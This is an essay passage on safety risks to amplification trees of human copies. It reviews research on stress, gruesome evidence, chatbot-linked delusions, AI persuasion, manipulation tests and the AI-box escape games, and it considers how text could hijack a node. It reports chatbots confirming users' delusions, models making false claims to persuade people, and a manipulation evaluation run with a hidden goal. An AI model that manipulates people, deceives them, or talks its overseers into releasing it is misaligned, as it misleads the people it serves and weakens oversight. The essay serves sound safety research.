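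However, a few people could react much worse than the average. If one person in ten did two standard deviations worse under stress and everyone else was unaffected, the average effect would also be about −0.20. If Hugh were that one person, the tree would have a much bigger problem than the average suggests, since every copy of him would react the same way. The experiments also left out people with known psychiatric disorders, who may be more sensitive.

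The harm to working memory depended on the task and the kind of stress. It was −0.30 on tasks that loaded memory heavily and only −0.05, which could be chance, on other tasks. In the best-controlled experiments with heavy loads, Shields and colleagues estimated it at −0.52. They also rated the severity of each source of stress on a five-point scale, and the harm grew by about 0.13 with each step. Upsetting videos were in the lowest category, and the highest included an hour of simulated captivity as a prisoner of war. Reading something upsetting probably belongs near the bottom too, where the effect on memory may be close to zero.

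One experiment fits that guess. In *Exploring stress response's role in executive function impairments*, young adults with difficult childhoods watched footage of either a school shooting or an ordinary lesson, then repeated strings of digits. Which video they watched made no clear difference to their scores.

Studies of logical reasoning come closer to a node's work, because in some of them the upsetting material is part of the argument that people have to judge. According to *Dissociable Neural Systems Underwrite Logical Reasoning in the Context of Induced Emotions*, most of these studies found that emotional content or mood makes people less accurate, whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. *How emotions affect logical reasoning* lists some possible reasons. Emotion may take up working memory, shift attention, or make people less willing to work at a hard problem.

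There are exceptions. Sad people sometimes think more systematically. In a study by Blanchette and colleagues, people who had lived through terrorist attacks reasoned better about terrorism than about neutral subjects, because they were less inclined to accept an argument just because they believed its conclusion. The same people reasoned worse about other unpleasant subjects. If Hugh had worked as a firefighter, he might likewise handle the survivors' accounts better than other grim material, but this would be hard to predict without testing him.

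Stress doesn't impair every kind of decision. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, pooled studies of people choosing between a small sum now and a larger one later, and found that stress made no difference. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes another meta-analysis, on decisions under uncertainty, in which stress affected decisions only when seeking rewards and taking risks was a bad idea.

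### Gruesome evidence in mock trials

Experiments with mock jurors can show whether emotion pushes a judgment in a particular direction, which memory tests can't, because researchers can give everyone the same case and change only how gruesome the evidence is. *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025) reviews nine such experiments, and the most striking results come from two by the psychologist Jessica Salerno. People who saw gruesome photographs in colour were more likely to find the defendant guilty than people who saw the same ones in black and white. Colour adds very little information about who committed a murder, so it probably didn't give people a better reason to convict.

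Disgust seemed to explain the difference. Six of the nine experiments tested whether disgust linked gruesome evidence to guilty verdicts, and three found that it did, including both of Salerno's. Van Doorn and colleagues gave these three more weight because they had better samples. Five of the six experiments that tested fear found that it played no such role, and most of those that tested sadness and anger found the same. Fear, which seems the most worrying emotion in a tree, therefore has the least support as a cause of biased verdicts.

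Press reports can exaggerate the effect of gruesome evidence. *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007) reported that such evidence made jurors up to five times more likely to convict. But in one of the studies behind that claim, 41.2% of students convicted after seeing gruesome photographs and 38.2% after seeing neutral ones. The study had 102 students in three groups, so the difference was probably one student. Both rates were higher than the rate without photographs, which suggests that photographs of any kind made the case more convincing. A 2018 meta-analysis that van Doorn and colleagues cite also found only a small difference between gruesome and neutral photographs.

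Even a small bias could do more damage than its size suggests if it affected how people judged other evidence. In *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses*, Salerno and Phalen (2020) gave people a civil case about a man badly hurt in a car accident who was suing the guardrail's manufacturer. Everyone read a description of the injury, and some also saw a picture of it. Those who saw the picture felt more disgust, and people who felt more disgust agreed more with the man's other evidence and less with the company's, though none of it concerned the injury. They were also more likely to find the company liable. The picture didn't change how much money they awarded.

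In the same way, a copy who saw photographs of a tunnel fire might judge the operator's maintenance records too harshly. If his parent asked for his reasons, he would talk about the records and perhaps not mention the photographs. Asking him about his feelings might not help. In an experiment with 108 Australian schoolteachers, 86% said emotion had played no part in their verdict. They may have been right, since the experiment found no sign that emotion had affected the verdicts, but people whose feelings had swayed them could easily say the same.

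Most of this evidence concerns pictures, while nodes mainly exchange text. *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) varied the words and the photographs separately. Gruesome descriptions changed neither how people felt nor how often they convicted. Only one of the nine experiments in the review relied on text alone. More graphic writing made its 128 students feel more stressed, but their stress didn't explain their verdicts. Salerno and Phalen's comparison also suggests that text has a weaker effect, because the group that only read about the injury was less disgusted. A project that wanted to protect Hugh could start by replacing photographs with written descriptions.

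The question a copy is asked matters too. Phalen (2018), in *The Impact of Gruesome Photographs on Forensic Judgments*, expected gruesome colour photographs to make people more likely to judge a defendant sane and fit to stand trial, since those judgments can lead to punishment. The photographs had no effect on forensic psychologists or on ordinary people, so expertise can't explain the result. Perhaps disgust makes people want to blame someone, and judging whether a defendant understands the court gives them less opportunity to do so. If so, a copy estimating the smoke in a tunnel may be safer than one deciding who was to blame for the fire.

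Jurors in these experiments knew that nobody would go to prison, and most of the experiments had fewer than 50 people in each group. Real jurors also talk to one another before they decide, which could calm them or harden their first impressions. A copy of Hugh has no such discussion unless the tree provides one, and then only with other copies of himself.

### Content moderators

Thousands of content moderators already read disturbing posts for a living and decide whether the posts break a platform's rules. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* notes that they often have only 10 to 30 seconds for each decision and may make thousands in a shift. Some of the material is banal, such as spam, but they can also see a great deal of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. Research on police officers and social workers has linked repeated exposure to other people's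 suffering with depression, anxiety and secondary traumatic stress, which means trauma symptoms caused by events that happened to others.

It is harder to work out how much of a moderator's distress comes from the material. Researchers don't randomly assign people to view disturbing posts for years, and the moderators who suffer most may quit before a study reaches them. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators for 18 months, which is better than a single survey, but all of them were in a resilience programme. People who join and stay in such a programme may differ from those who don't, and the programme may also change how they feel.

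The outcomes in that study were also the moderators' own reports of their well-being, which matter to employers but don't show how often a distressed moderator makes the wrong decision. A company could measure this error rate by slipping posts with known answers into the queue, as the researchers did with mammograms, and comparing decisions made just after an upsetting post with those made just after a harmless one. A tree's designers would learn more from that comparison than from another survey of burnout.

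Burnout builds up over months, so a copy of Hugh that exists for one question has no time to develop it. Burnout may still affect the tree through the original Hugh, who has to answer many example questions to train the model. If some of these are disturbing, he accumulates exposure as a moderator does, and the model learns from what he writes even on his worst days. Thousands of copies would then answer as a tired and jumpy man would, even though none of them had read anything upsetting.

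### Flashing lights

The clearest example of an input that shuts down a person's judgment is a flashing light, which carries no meaning. In December 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* broadcast in Japan included a sequence of coloured lights that flashed about 12 times a second. The sequence lasted only four to six seconds, depending on the account, but *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 children had seizures. For 76% of the people affected, it was their first seizure, according to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*.

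The lights worked by exciting the part of the brain that handles vision. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that in people with photosensitive epilepsy, a seizure can start once a flash or pattern stimulates enough neurons there. About one person in 4,000 has the condition. The seizure doesn't depend on what the viewer believes or how carefully he thinks. Some people can't look away. *Reflex Epilepsy* reports that about 10% of patients whose seizures come from television feel a "compulsive attraction" towards the screen before the seizure begins.

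The meaning of a written question can't trigger a seizure this way, because the trigger is the flash or pattern itself. In a rare condition, the act of reading brings on seizures, whatever the text says, but a project would notice if Hugh had it. Flashing lights could reach him through faulty software or an attached video, and a harmful pattern could reach him in a picture. Neither would affect a model that imitates Hugh and receives only text.

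The broadcast is still a useful precedent, because nobody meant to hurt the children. The animators presumably just wanted an exciting scene, although doctors had known since the 1940s that flickering light could set off abnormal brain activity, and three British viewers had seizures during a commercial in 1993. Most of the people affected had no way of knowing they were at risk, and Hugh might not know about a weakness of his own either. A trigger like this harms a small minority of an ordinary audience, but if everyone watching were a copy of Hugh, it would harm either nobody or almost everybody.

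Because the cause of photosensitive seizures is known, doctors can test for photosensitivity by flashing lights at different rates while recording a patient's brain activity. Broadcasters now limit flashes to three a second and to a quarter of the screen, and seizures blamed on television became less common in Japan after the rules came in, according to *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children*. The same paper describes two children who had seizures after using toy pens with flashing lights, which the broadcasting rules don't cover. *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* says that the London 2012 Olympics organizers withdrew a promotional film after viewers reported seizures, although their accounts didn't include medical confirmation. Distressing text has no comparable test or limit because nobody has found a comparable mechanism.

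### Delusions and chatbots

Some recent reports describe people who lost contact with reality while using AI chatbots, which news stories often call "AI psychosis". These cases look more relevant to an amplification tree than flashing lights do, because a chatbot's messages are text. Psychosis includes delusions, which are beliefs that a person keeps despite any evidence against them, so a parent who sent a correction to a deluded copy would probably fail to persuade it.

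In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), Shah and Morrin describe a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. His chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. But he had also taken drugs that can cause psychosis, and Shah and Morrin blame these for starting the episode.

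In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had special powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she had delusions and was hearing voices. She had also had a fever and gone a week without sleep, either of which can cause confusion. The chatbot may have made her ill, or she may have used it more because she was becoming ill, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

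Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that both the user and the chatbot contribute. A vulnerable person talks to a chatbot intensively, and the chatbot agrees too readily and makes things up, which strengthens beliefs that a friend might have questioned. They call this mechanism provisional. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* identifies four delusional themes that recur in the reported cases. Chatbots might encourage particular beliefs, or people who are becoming psychotic might build their delusions around whatever technology they are using.

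Case reports can't show how common this is, because doctors write up unusual patients and never meet the users who had similar conversations and stayed well. Coincidences are also likely because so many people use chatbots. Aquilina cites a survey in which a quarter of almost 11,000 teenagers said they had used chatbots for mental health support. With that many users, some will become psychotic for unrelated reasons, and their parents will find the messages afterwards. To find out whether chatbots add to the risk, researchers would need to compare similar people who use them more or less often, and to establish whether heavy use began before the symptoms.

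Even if chatbots cause some cases, months of conversation are very different from one question and a few replies. The nearest equivalent in a tree would be a Hugh at the root who worked on the same problem for weeks. His copies wouldn't be trying to please him, but they would share his suspicions and might confirm them as readily as a chatbot would.

### One frightened copy

A moderator may be less shocked by the hundredth violent post than by the first, but every fresh copy who opens the survivors' accounts is reading them for the first time. Experiments with a single exposure are therefore the best guide to how he would react. The effect may also last for as long as he works. Shields and colleagues found that the harm to working memory was larger in experiments that left a longer gap between the stress and the test, though they had expected it to fade with time. Those experiments also tended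 to be better controlled, which may explain the difference.

His situation could be worse than a volunteer's in other ways. A volunteer can leave the laboratory, and a moderator can take a break or talk to a colleague. A copy of Hugh works alone, and if the tree's rules require an answer, he has to write one however he feels. A model that imitates him will also have learned to carry on, unless its training included examples of him stopping.

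The experiments also can't show how the worst material would affect judgment, because researchers have a duty not to traumatize their volunteers and so use material that most people can cope with. The project could give Hugh routine calculations after a moderately upsetting account and after a dull one, and compare his mistakes. If he did equally well on both, it would be reasonable to trust him with ordinary accident reports. The result would be much weaker evidence of how he would react to something far more disturbing than anyone could ethically show him.

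## How far words alone can move or take over a person

A calm, well-argued message may change what a copy of Hugh believes or wants, even if nothing in it upsets him. In many experiments on persuasion, political scientists have usually found small changes of opinion that fade. However, some alignment researchers think the right text could turn even a careful person against his task, and they point out that people have given up their old lives for a religion or a political cause. Both could be right, because the experiments measure how ordinary messages affect ordinary readers, and the worry is about a rare message or a rare reader.

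### Campaigns that change almost nobody's mind

Election campaigns provide some of the best evidence that persuasion is hard. In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which voters a campaign will contact and compare them with voters it leaves alone. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combines 40 such experiments and puts the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate at zero. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence about personal contact tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero. According to Mother Jones, advertising a few months before an election appeared more effective, but its effect had worn off by Election Day.

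The zero is an average, and some voters did change their minds. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing group, ran early experiments to find out which kinds of people responded. Those people stayed persuadable until Election Day. In one state, focusing on them produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than focusing on voters chosen by polls, experience and intuition.

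A general election is also an unusually hard test of persuasion, because voters know each candidate's party and most of them decide on that basis. Hugh has no party label to go by when he reads about a tunnel, so a good argument might move him further.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) looked for political advertisements that worked unusually well. In 59 experiments with about 34,000 Americans, the average advertisement changed people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point. The effect varied little with the message, the sponsor or the viewer's party. Coppock has also found that the same information usually moves people on opposite sides of an issue in the same direction and by similar amounts.

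This is reassuring, but the similarity is between groups. The same voter can't both see an advertisement and not see it, so these experiments can't measure the effect on one person. If an advertisement completely won over one viewer in 500 and had no effect on the others, the average effect would be 0.2 percentage points, and researchers would probably conclude that it didn't work.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier explains why persuasion so often fails. If people believed everything they heard, others would exploit them, so evolution should have favoured some defences. Mercier argues that people compare a message with what they already believe, judge its arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. By default, they reject a surprising claim that comes without a good argument or a trusted source.

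Two of these defences are weaker in a tree. The speaker is usually another copy of Hugh, so he has every reason to think it competent and honest, and he often knows too little about the subject to have firm beliefs. He then has only the arguments to judge by, and they can be convincing but wrong.

### Conversations with AI models

Arguments can change beliefs that people have held for years. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 then answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still as low two months later. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human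 debater 64% of the time, excluding ties.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes conversations with AI persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people by 8.3 points on average, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Some techniques that psychologists recommend, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

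Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This added 2.3 points for open models and about 0.6 for commercial ones. They estimated that the best combination of everything they tried would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. If so, a copy of Hugh who honestly collects every point in favour of the tunnel could mislead his parent in the same way.

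These experiments compared models with each other but didn't show how models compare with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited several kinds of human persuader and offered the best of them cash prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which issues to argue and had three weeks' notice. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

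| Persuader | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The AI models seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down and shortened their messages to match, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

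People were poor at noticing false claims. They were hardly more likely to think a persuader was lying when it made more of them, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The fading of a message's effect over time doesn't protect an amplification tree. A copy of Hugh reads a message and writes his answer within hours, so the answer depends on how far the message moves him that day. His parent in the tree may then use the answer long after the original Hugh would have changed his mind back.

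### Arguing for something false

In most of these conversations, the models argued for political positions that reasonable people hold. A tree's designers also need to know whether models can persuade people of things that are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked almost 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be chance. The standard version, with its safeguards, was about as effective.

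Some people moved much further than the average. After a conversation in which standard GPT-4o made up evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. In the first experiment, 7% of people moved at least 40 points towards a theory, and 16% moved at least 40 points away from one. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes. But average belief started at 55, which left less room to rise than to fall, so the scale may account for part of the gap.

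The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the experiment, another conversation corrected the model's false claims, and belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. The person who had been 99% confident ended at 10%. So a parent who discovers that a survey is false has a good chance of correcting a misled copy. Discovering it is the difficult part, and the researchers didn't have to do that because they already knew the model had been misleading people.

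An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6. Some of the effect remained because a model can select true facts and leave out the context that would explain them. So a parent could have a copy check each sentence of a tunnel report, find every sentence true, and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a theory by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 received the same instructions but usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

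People were more cautious about acting on their new beliefs. Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post before and after the conversation and say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguing for one raised that share by at most 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. A copy of Hugh who adopts a strange belief may likewise hesitate to act on it.

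### Developers' tests for manipulation

Some AI developers now test whether their models can manipulate people. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for handling severe risks. The danger threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) describes this threshold as exploratory. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability.

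*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a test. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, as opposed to persuading them with evidence. About 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India took part. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read cards that argued for one side. In one version, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, while in the other it had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive.

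In the conversations about public policy, 30% of the model's messages contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 9% when it wasn't. Both versions changed people's minds more often than the cards did, but the extra manipulation made no clear difference. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, and attacks on an opposing group correlated with more. These correlations don't establish cause, since the model may have tried fear on people who were already resisting, or fear may have put them off.

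Results in one setting were a poor guide to results in another. The model was most effective when discussing investments and least effective when discussing health, and people in India responded differently from people in the other two countries. So a Hugh who resists bad arguments about transport may resist them less when the subject is money.

More capable models may also persuade better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which models tried to change opinions on nine controversial topics. The more capable models succeeded more, while weaker ones often strengthened the opinion they were arguing against. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from making a model a hundred times larger.

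These tests measure how far a model moves thousands of people on average, which is what a developer worried about mass manipulation needs to know. The designers of an amplification tree need to know instead whether any message could take over one careful person.

### The case for hijacking

Udell gives three reasons to think that a text could do more than change a researcher's opinion. The first is ideological conversion. Political and religious arguments have led people to abandon their old goals, spread a new message and fight its rivals. People heard or read these arguments, so some sequences of words can evidently replace a person's goals.

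Udell doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. The project can choose someone who isn't easily swept up in a cause, warn him about arguments that target his values, and copy him while he is in a careful, professional frame of mind. The best counterexample may be a researcher changed by a careful argument, such as the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord, who founded a group whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, has credited the influence of a 1972 essay by Peter Singer on the duty to help people in poverty. Anyone can read the essay in an hour, and it appeals to the careful frame of mind that Udell hopes will protect the researcher.

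But Ord didn't start deceiving his colleagues. A conversion makes a node dangerous in Udell's sense only if the person acquires new goals and also decides to pursue them by giving false answers to people who trust him. Many converts instead tell everyone they meet about their new goals. If a copy of Hugh writes back that tunnels no longer matter and his parent should give to charity, he has failed to answer the question but hasn't given a false answer.

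Udell's second case is a proof that Hugh will be tortured unless he gives a particular answer. Udell finds this more worrying than conversion because it could work on a level-headed person who is on his guard. Such a proof might come from a program that Hugh had asked to work out the consequences of his theories about the world, and the victims would be simulated copies of him.

The proof would have to show that somebody is able and willing to carry out the threat, will know how Hugh answered, and will spare him if he complies. Logic alone can't establish any of this, so the proof would have to rely on Hugh's theories about the world, which he could reasonably trust less than the proof's logic. He also has a reason to refuse even a threat he believes, because someone who can predict that he will never give in has nothing to gain by threatening him. This defence fails if the threatener predicts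 badly or if Hugh loses his nerve.

Udell acknowledges that nobody has yet found a convincing argument of this kind. In 2010 a member of the online forum LessWrong posted one that some people took seriously, about a future AI that might punish those who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. A few readers found it distressing, and Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, deleted the post. The argument has since become famous, and most people who hear it seem to dismiss it. This suggests that the argument is weak for most readers, but it doesn't rule out a stronger one.

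The third argument is that the brain did not evolve to be secure. Mercier would reply that evolution did favour defences against misleading speech, since being fooled has always been harmful. Both points have some force. Those defences could only evolve against the speakers our ancestors met, who were other people with limited time and knowledge. They didn't have to be perfect, and they were never tested against messages that a computer had selected from millions of candidates. Mercier's argument is therefore strongest for the kinds of text that people already write.

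### Converts, fraud victims and the AI box

Real conversions are usually slower and less reliable than readers might infer from Udell's argument. Critics accused the Unification Church, often called the Moonies, of brainwashing. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied about 1,000 people who attended the church's residential workshops near London in 1979. About nine in ten didn't join, and most of those who did left within a few years. In an earlier study of the same movement in America, John Lofland and Rodney Stark found that converts had usually become close to members before they accepted the beliefs.

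Coercion doesn't guarantee that persuasion will succeed either. During the Korean War, Chinese captors gave American prisoners long courses of political instruction and controlled their food, company and mail. When the war ended, 21 of the several thousand surviving prisoners chose to stay with the Communists. Others may have changed their views and gone home anyway.

Philosophical arguments can have a modest but measurable effect on what people do. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) randomly assigned university students to discuss the ethics of eating meat or of giving to charity. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52% among the others. If the argument had been irresistible, far more of them would have stopped buying meat.

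Fraud provides better evidence that an informed person can make a terrible decision quickly. In 2024 Charlotte Cowles, a financial-advice columnist, described how callers who claimed to be from Amazon and the US government persuaded her in one day to put $50,000 in a shoebox and hand it to a stranger. Her goals hadn't changed. She thought she was protecting her family and her savings, so in the terms used for a tree she was misled, not hijacked. Unlike a copy of Hugh, she could have hung up and called her husband or the police.

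The informal "AI box" games come closest to testing one careful person who knows what is coming. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a dangerous AI would be safe if it could communicate only by text, since its guard could refuse to release it. He offered to play the AI, with a doubter as the guard. They talked by text for at least two hours, and the guard won by not agreeing to let the AI out. The rules forbade Yudkowsky from offering real money or favours. He won the first two games. He later played three more for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped.

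Three wins in five games show that a person can persuade some confident, forewarned opponents to do something they had said they wouldn't do, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen. The results are consistent with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%, and the guards were volunteers. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell why the losing guards gave in. A guard may have accepted an argument about what he ought to do in real life, or he may have decided that his character in the story would open the box. There was no real AI to release, and he had little to lose from a bad decision.

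### From averages to extremes

Small average effects don't limit how strongly the most extreme text could affect someone. The average could be small even if some message hijacks a few readers, like the imagined advertisement that wins over one viewer in 500, or if some message could hijack almost anyone but is so unusual that models hardly ever write it. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues collected about 91,000 persuasive conversations in their experiments. Even if none of these hijacked anybody, the true rate could be as high as one in 30,000 (at 95% confidence). If every node in a tree of 1.1 billion had one such conversation, up to about 36,000 nodes could be hijacked. This is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and most nodes wouldn't be talking to anyone who was trying to persuade them. But the experiments are far too small to show that a large tree would be safe.

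These experiments give some reason to doubt that a far more persuasive text is close at hand. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the ability of each of 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The best shifted people by 9.9 points, not much more than the average debater and 4 points less than the AI. Different advertisements also had similar effects in the experiments by Coppock and his co-authors. If persuasive power had extreme outliers, a few debaters or advertisements might stand far above the others, but nobody has seen that, at least among messages that people and current models produce. The experiments are weaker evidence against a text that works in some other way, because results from the tested messages may not apply to it.

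Conversions are also weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that words can be a reliable weapon. We hear about a manifesto from the people it converted, not from those who put it down after a page. A hypothetical book with ten million readers and ten thousand converts would be historically important, but it would have failed to convert 99.9% of its readers. Those readers would also have chosen to open it, and many would probably have been unhappy with their lives or already sympathetic.

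Hugh differs from these converts because the project chooses him for his judgment and can warn him. How much the choice helps depends on whether anyone can recognize a resistant person in advance. Costello and colleagues used a statistical model to predict who would be easiest to persuade. The gap in belief between people who heard a case for a theory and people who heard a case against it was 39 points in the quarter predicted to be easiest to persuade and 17.5 points in the quarter predicted to be hardest. Education made people only slightly more resistant, and political views made no reliable difference. Judging by these results, choosing Hugh carefully might more than halve the effect of an ordinary argument, but he could still be persuaded.

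Repeated attempts to persuade one person could overcome his resistance more easily than a single attempt on each of many people. The argument that works best on the average person may not persuade Hugh, but one that most people find silly might, because it appeals to one of his particular beliefs. The small gain from tailoring in the 2025 experiments is only weak evidence against this. The models in those experiments had information about a person's age, politics and reasons for an opinion, but they couldn't test a thousand arguments on a copy of that person and keep the one that worked.

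### Length, repeated contact and trust

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a single 200-word message instead of holding a conversation. The message shifted their opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation with the same model. So 200 words can change a reader's opinion of a transport policy, at least for a while. Much shorter texts would have room for fewer claims, which seem to produce most of the persuasion in these experiments.

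Replacing someone's goals presumably takes more. Udell asks readers to recall the last argument that really changed their mind about right and wrong, and consider its length. He can't rule out that a 280-character message could do it, but he thinks a book has a much better chance. A commenter pointed out that the first message only has to make Hugh curious enough to ask another question. Each reply can prompt a further question, until he has read the equivalent of a book in small pieces. If each piece goes to a fresh copy of Hugh who sees none of the others, nobody reads the whole argument. The danger is greatest for a parent who keeps asking about the same idea.

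Repeated contact also gives a persuader time to find out what works and the target time to form an attachment. There was time for both with the Moonies' converts and with the people who became deluded during months of conversation with chatbots, though illness or drugs may have played a part in the delusions. A copy who answers one question and stops has little time to become attached to anybody, but he also can't sleep on an argument, ask a friend or hear the other side.

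Trust may be the tree's biggest weakness. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while people who used it often were harder to persuade, perhaps because they had learned from its mistakes. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuaders and listeners were strangers, and a message from someone the listener knows could have a larger effect. Hugh knows no one better than himself, so when a copy writes that the evidence for the tunnel convinced him, his parent knows exactly how careful the writer usually is.

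The project could warn Hugh that some answers come from copies who have read something misleading. A general warning might not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive. A more practical precaution is for Hugh to ask a fresh copy for the best case against the tunnel before he reads the case for it. Costello and colleagues' corrections worked because they answered particular false claims, and a copy who has seen only the enthusiastic report may not think to look for them.

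## How a tree can produce harmful questions that nobody intended

In the persuasion experiments, somebody always wanted to change the listener's mind, but in a tree, a copy of Hugh could receive a harmful question even though everyone involved only wants to know whether to build a tunnel. The question could arise because the copies ask so many, or because a sensible line of research leads to it. A parent could favour a misleading text because it is convincing, or a search program could return one. Someone outside the tree could also send an innocent-looking message that leads the copies to write the harmful question themselves.

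### More questions, and stranger ones

In the simplest case, a harmful question comes up by chance. Someone asks an ordinary question, such as whether the tunnel is worth its cost, and the copies split it up until they have asked about everything that might matter. Nothing selects for harmful questions, but each new question is another chance to hit one. A person who considers one hard question a day considers about 18,000 in 50 years. A tree with 1.1 billion nodes contains as many questions as 60,000 such people would consider, and over ten times the 10⁸ that Christiano felt fairly safe about.

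This number is less alarming when compared with how much people already think. If each node takes a day, the whole tree involves about as much thinking as the world's eight billion people do in three hours. If ordinary questions often turned people against their work, we would have noticed. But this is less reassuring for larger trees, since five more levels would bring the total to about 38 years of thinking by everyone alive. The comparison also relies on the experience of billions of different people, and Hugh may have a weakness that few of them share.

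The strangeness of the questions may be a bigger problem than their number. To value the tunnel, a copy might have to decide how much weight to give people 300 years from now, some of whom will be born only if the city builds it. Hugh has had little practice with questions like that. Wei Dai came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs and badly outside it. He had previously assumed that people behave badly only in rare cases, as software with bugs does. If his later view is right, Hugh will fail more often as questions get less familiar, and tests on familiar questions will underestimate his failure rate.

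Another researcher replied that snap judgments probably do fail in unfamiliar settings, but that careful reasoning has worked well in places very unlike those where humans evolved. Wei Dai thought that careful reasoning might reach the right answer eventually and still be wrong very often in the short run, which is all the time a copy of Hugh has.

### Subjects that lead towards trouble

Copies choose their next question because it is relevant, but a series of relevant questions can end in a dangerous one. Suppose a copy studying the tunnel's security asks how the city should respond to an extortionist. The next copy asks when it makes sense to give in to threats, and the one after that asks what happens if the extortionist can predict the city's decision. Finally, a copy has to work out which threat would be hardest for a careful person to refuse, which means thinking up a threat that might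 work on the copy himself.

The average rate of harmful questions can understate this danger. If one question in a billion is harmful overall, but one in a thousand is harmful in some narrow subject, a tree with 10,000 questions about that subject will contain about ten harmful ones.

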